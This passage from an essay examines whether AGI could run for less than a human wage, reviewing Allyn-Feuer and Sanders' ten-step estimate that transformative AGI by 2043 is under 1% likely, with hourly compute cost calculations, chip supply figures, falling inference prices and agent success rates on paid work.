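Some human behaviour is hard to learn in this sense. Suppose someone has memorised a secret key and answers every message in a strong code. A machine that saw only the messages and answers could not predict the next answer without breaking the code. Another person could not do so either, and this failure would not show that they lacked general intelligence. A useful proof would have to show that machines cannot learn some behaviour that people can learn from one another.

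The way children learn makes such a proof harder to imagine. They learn to speak and act like the people around them within a few years, from far less data than language models use. They start with preferences that evolution built into their brains, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same preferences. If human thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, a proof that ruled out every efficient method would also have to rule out the one children use.

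## Running an AGI for less than a human wage

Even a system that developers can afford to train may cost more to use than the people it would replace.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed argument that this cost will hold AGI back. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between about 10% and 45%. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in wide use. They set the limit at $25 an hour, which is more than about 90% of the world's workers earn. The $25 has to cover computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one.

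### Ten steps to 2043

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
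| Wars do not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. The second step is there because people take decades to learn many skills, and much of that learning has to happen in order. An AI cook that improves its soufflé after each attempt can't bake a hundred in a row any faster than a person can.

The two computing steps, running cost and production, have a joint probability of 7.4%. If both were certain, the overall probability would rise to 5.4%, still below the judges' range.

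### From the brain to an hourly price

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's range. They start from the usual estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s and multiply it by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and by about 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. They assume that an H100 does 1e15 FLOP/s of useful work and would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. A machine that computes as much as a brain would then cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

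They did not assume that an AGI must match the brain. They spread their probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more, and combined this with a forecast of how much computing a dollar would buy. These combinations bring the cost of computing down to about $2.50 an hour, which leaves room for the other costs:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | Improvement needed in computing per dollar | Probability of at least that improvement | Both |
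|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 or less | 10% | 10× | 98% | 9.8% |
| 1e17 | 10% | 100× | 48% | 4.8% |
| 1e18 | 10% | 1,000× | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1e19 | 10% | 10,000× | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1e20 or more | 60% | Over 10,000× | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The last column adds up to about 16%. Better chips alone would not raise it much. The probability would be 20% if a hundredfold improvement were certain, and 30% if a thousandfold improvement were. Using Carlsmith's probabilities would raise it far more, because he put 75% on 1e17 FLOP/s or less, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put 20% on that range. However, Carlsmith asked a somewhat different question, which was how little computing could be enough with the right software. An early AGI might be badly designed and need more.

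A brain-sized system that needs 1e21 FLOP/s would also use about $100,000 of electricity an hour on H100s. A hundred million such systems would draw roughly as much power as Earth receives from the sun. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore concluded that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computing than a brain.

For the production step, they asked what it would take for AGIs to do a tenth of the world's work, about a trillion hours a year. If each AGI needed 1e16 to 1e18 FLOP/s, this would take 2 billion to 200 billion H100s. Chips a hundred times as good would reduce that to between 20 million and 2 billion, with 30 to 3,000 large power plants to run them. New chip factories take three to five years to build, so they gave this step a 46% chance.

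### The price at three levels of computing

The same calculation is easy to repeat with the assumptions used earlier for training: an H100 with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour. For a system that needs 1e16 FLOP/s:

1e16 ÷ (1e15 × 0.4) = 25 H100s

25 × $2 = $50 an hour

That is twice the $25 limit. The cost would have been $119 at $4.76 an hour, the lowest cloud price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found in May 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's newer B300 delivers 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 when it runs one model as an agent, though part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers.

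| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Cost per hour | Cost per hour at 12× the performance per dollar | Copies that 20 million H100s could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 0.25 | $0.50 | $0.04 | 80 million |
| 1e16 | 25 | $50 | $4 | 800,000 |
| 1e18 | 2,500 | $5,000 | $420 | 8,000 |
| 1e20 | 250,000 | $500,000 | $42,000 | 80 |

The break-even point is 5e15 FLOP/s on H100s and 6e16 at the better price. Serious estimates of the brain's computing fall both above and below these figures, so AGI would already be cheap to run or far too expensive, depending on the estimate.

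Today's language models are near the top of the table. A model that uses 1e12 parameters for each token and writes 35 tokens a second needs 7e13 FLOP/s. This leaves out the computing needed for reading. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, can need much more computing for reading because it rereads its instructions, files and earlier results as it goes.

List prices give a rough check. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At 35 tokens a second, an hour of writing costs $2.52. If the agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, the total is about $15 an hour, and if it reads 128, about $67. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses both ratios to represent agents' work. Actual bills can be lower because a provider can store the results of earlier reading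 and reuse them.

Training adds to the hourly price too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed one full training run for every billion hours of work. A run of 1e28 FLOP, costing about $14 billion, would then add about $14 an hour. If the model did a trillion hours of work, the run would add about a cent an hour.

### Objections to the 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that multiplying probabilities makes the conclusion of any long enough list of steps look unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each, for example, multiply to 11%. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and they say theirs do. For instance, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster in a world that is close to AGI.

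The production step doesn't seem to follow this rule fully. In nearly two thirds of the cases where AGI passes their cost test, it needs 1e16 FLOP/s or less, and in only about 6% does it need 1e18 or more. Yet they calculated the number of chips required for the whole range from 1e16 to 1e18. They also wrote that production would be easy if AGI needed little computing, so their figures support a probability well above 46% for this step.

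Some of the steps may not be necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think AGI could transform the economy without robots to set the robot step to 100%, which raises their overall estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. Setting the computing steps and the learning step to 100% as well would raise it to 23%. The argument therefore depends on pessimism about several steps, not just the computing ones.

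Critics also object to using the brain as the starting point. A call-centre worker's brain runs a visual system, a sense of smell and athletic reflexes all day, and an AI doing that job could leave them out, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out. However, engineers have rarely matched the efficiency of muscles or photosynthesis, so a first AGI might need more computing than a brain. Because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the question open, they gave every order of magnitude in their range the same probability. That was reasonable in 2023, but models that run on about 1e14 FLOP/s can now often finish a day's work in software. This makes the low end of the range considerably more likely than the high end, even though none of these models is an AGI.

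### Falling prices and growing capacity

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computing per dollar to improve about 38-fold in fifteen years if the trend continued. Epoch AI has measured an improvement of 49% a year since 2023, which would compound to about 400-fold over fifteen years.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, because software improves as well. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score in January 2025 at $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later at $0.0004, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade,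 nem as baterias*.

Developers may tune models to such tests, and a good score doesn't show that a model can do useful work. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Part of the early drop may just come from the first developer no longer being able to charge extra.

Still, these rates suggest that an expensive AGI would not stay expensive for long. If the first one cost $5,000 an hour, a 13-fold annual decline would cut that to $25 in about two years. A decline of 32% a quarter would take about three and a half years.

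The capacity to run many copies is also growing quickly, by the 4.6-fold a year mentioned earlier, a figure from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains why this capacity grew faster than the chips' arithmetic speed. Li's index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context, so it depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the world's capacity by this measure but only 50% of its peak arithmetic speed.

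The index measures potential, and in a check with one model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. Growth in capacity per chip will probably slow. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised it eightfold, but Epoch AI expects the next generation to raise it only about 2.2-fold.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. The production step in the 2043 argument was based on about 250 million machines, each doing one person's job half of the time. So for systems the size of today's models, the world may have enough chips within a few years. For systems that need 1e16 FLOP/s, the low estimate is 2 billion H100s. That is about seven times the stock that even flat spending would produce by the end of 2029,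 which leaves 13 years to make up the difference before 2043.

### Why a task can cost more while thinking gets cheaper

Models now solve harder problems partly by writing out more reasoning before they answer, which adds to the cost of every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this was replacing increases in model size as the main source of progress, and that the best AI would no longer be nearly free to use. In a later analysis, summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think longer, with more steps and more use of tools. If he is right, much of the gain from training permanently raises the cost of running the models.

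A model that needs 1e14 FLOP/s costs $0.50 an hour on H100s. Making the 500 attempts at a proof from the earlier example all at once would take 500 copies, which would cost $250 an hour and need 5e16 FLOP/s. A small model that needs that many attempts to find an answer is no cheaper than a much larger one that finds it immediately.

Agents add further costs because each turn of a task may add to what the model has to read, and Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts a typical agent's task at 20 to 100 turns. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimated how fast the world's Blackwell chips could write text at the end of 2025 with one large open model. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second if the model read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, and 500 million, one fortieth as much, if it read 128,000. The lower rate is enough for about 14 million agents writing 35 tokens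 a second each.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord with results from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Newer models reach the same score with much less reasoning, and according to gu-log the cost falls five- to tenfold a year. Denain's figures concern abilities that models already have, while Ord's argument concerns the cost of new ones, so the figures don't refute it. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how accuracy on many tasks improves with more spending on running a model, while the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly.

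A first AGI could therefore be expensive to run even if last year's models cost almost nothing. Demand may also push prices up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce tokens 3.4-fold. Apple reportedly already lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or $37.50 an hour over an eight-hour day, on top of their salaries.

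### Paid work

Hourly prices mean little unless the work is good enough to use. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

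The success rate affects the price directly:

cost per usable project = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

At a 2.5% success rate, a client pays for an average of 40 attempts per usable project, compared with 2.4 at 41.3%. If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, the cost per usable project would have fallen about 17-fold in 13 months. It probably fell by less, since a high effort setting means more reasoning per attempt.

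The index covers only projects that people can do remotely, whereas the 2043 argument requires AGI to do nearly all valuable work. Models also still fall short at ordinary office work. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the report's standard for an employee.

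Until models are more reliable, somebody has to check their results, and that person's wage is part of the running cost. If a reviewer earns $50 an hour and spends half an hour on each attempt, and 41.3% of attempts succeed, checking adds about $60 to the cost of each usable project. At the list prices above, $60 would pay for about four hours of work by an agent that reads 25 tokens for every one it writes.
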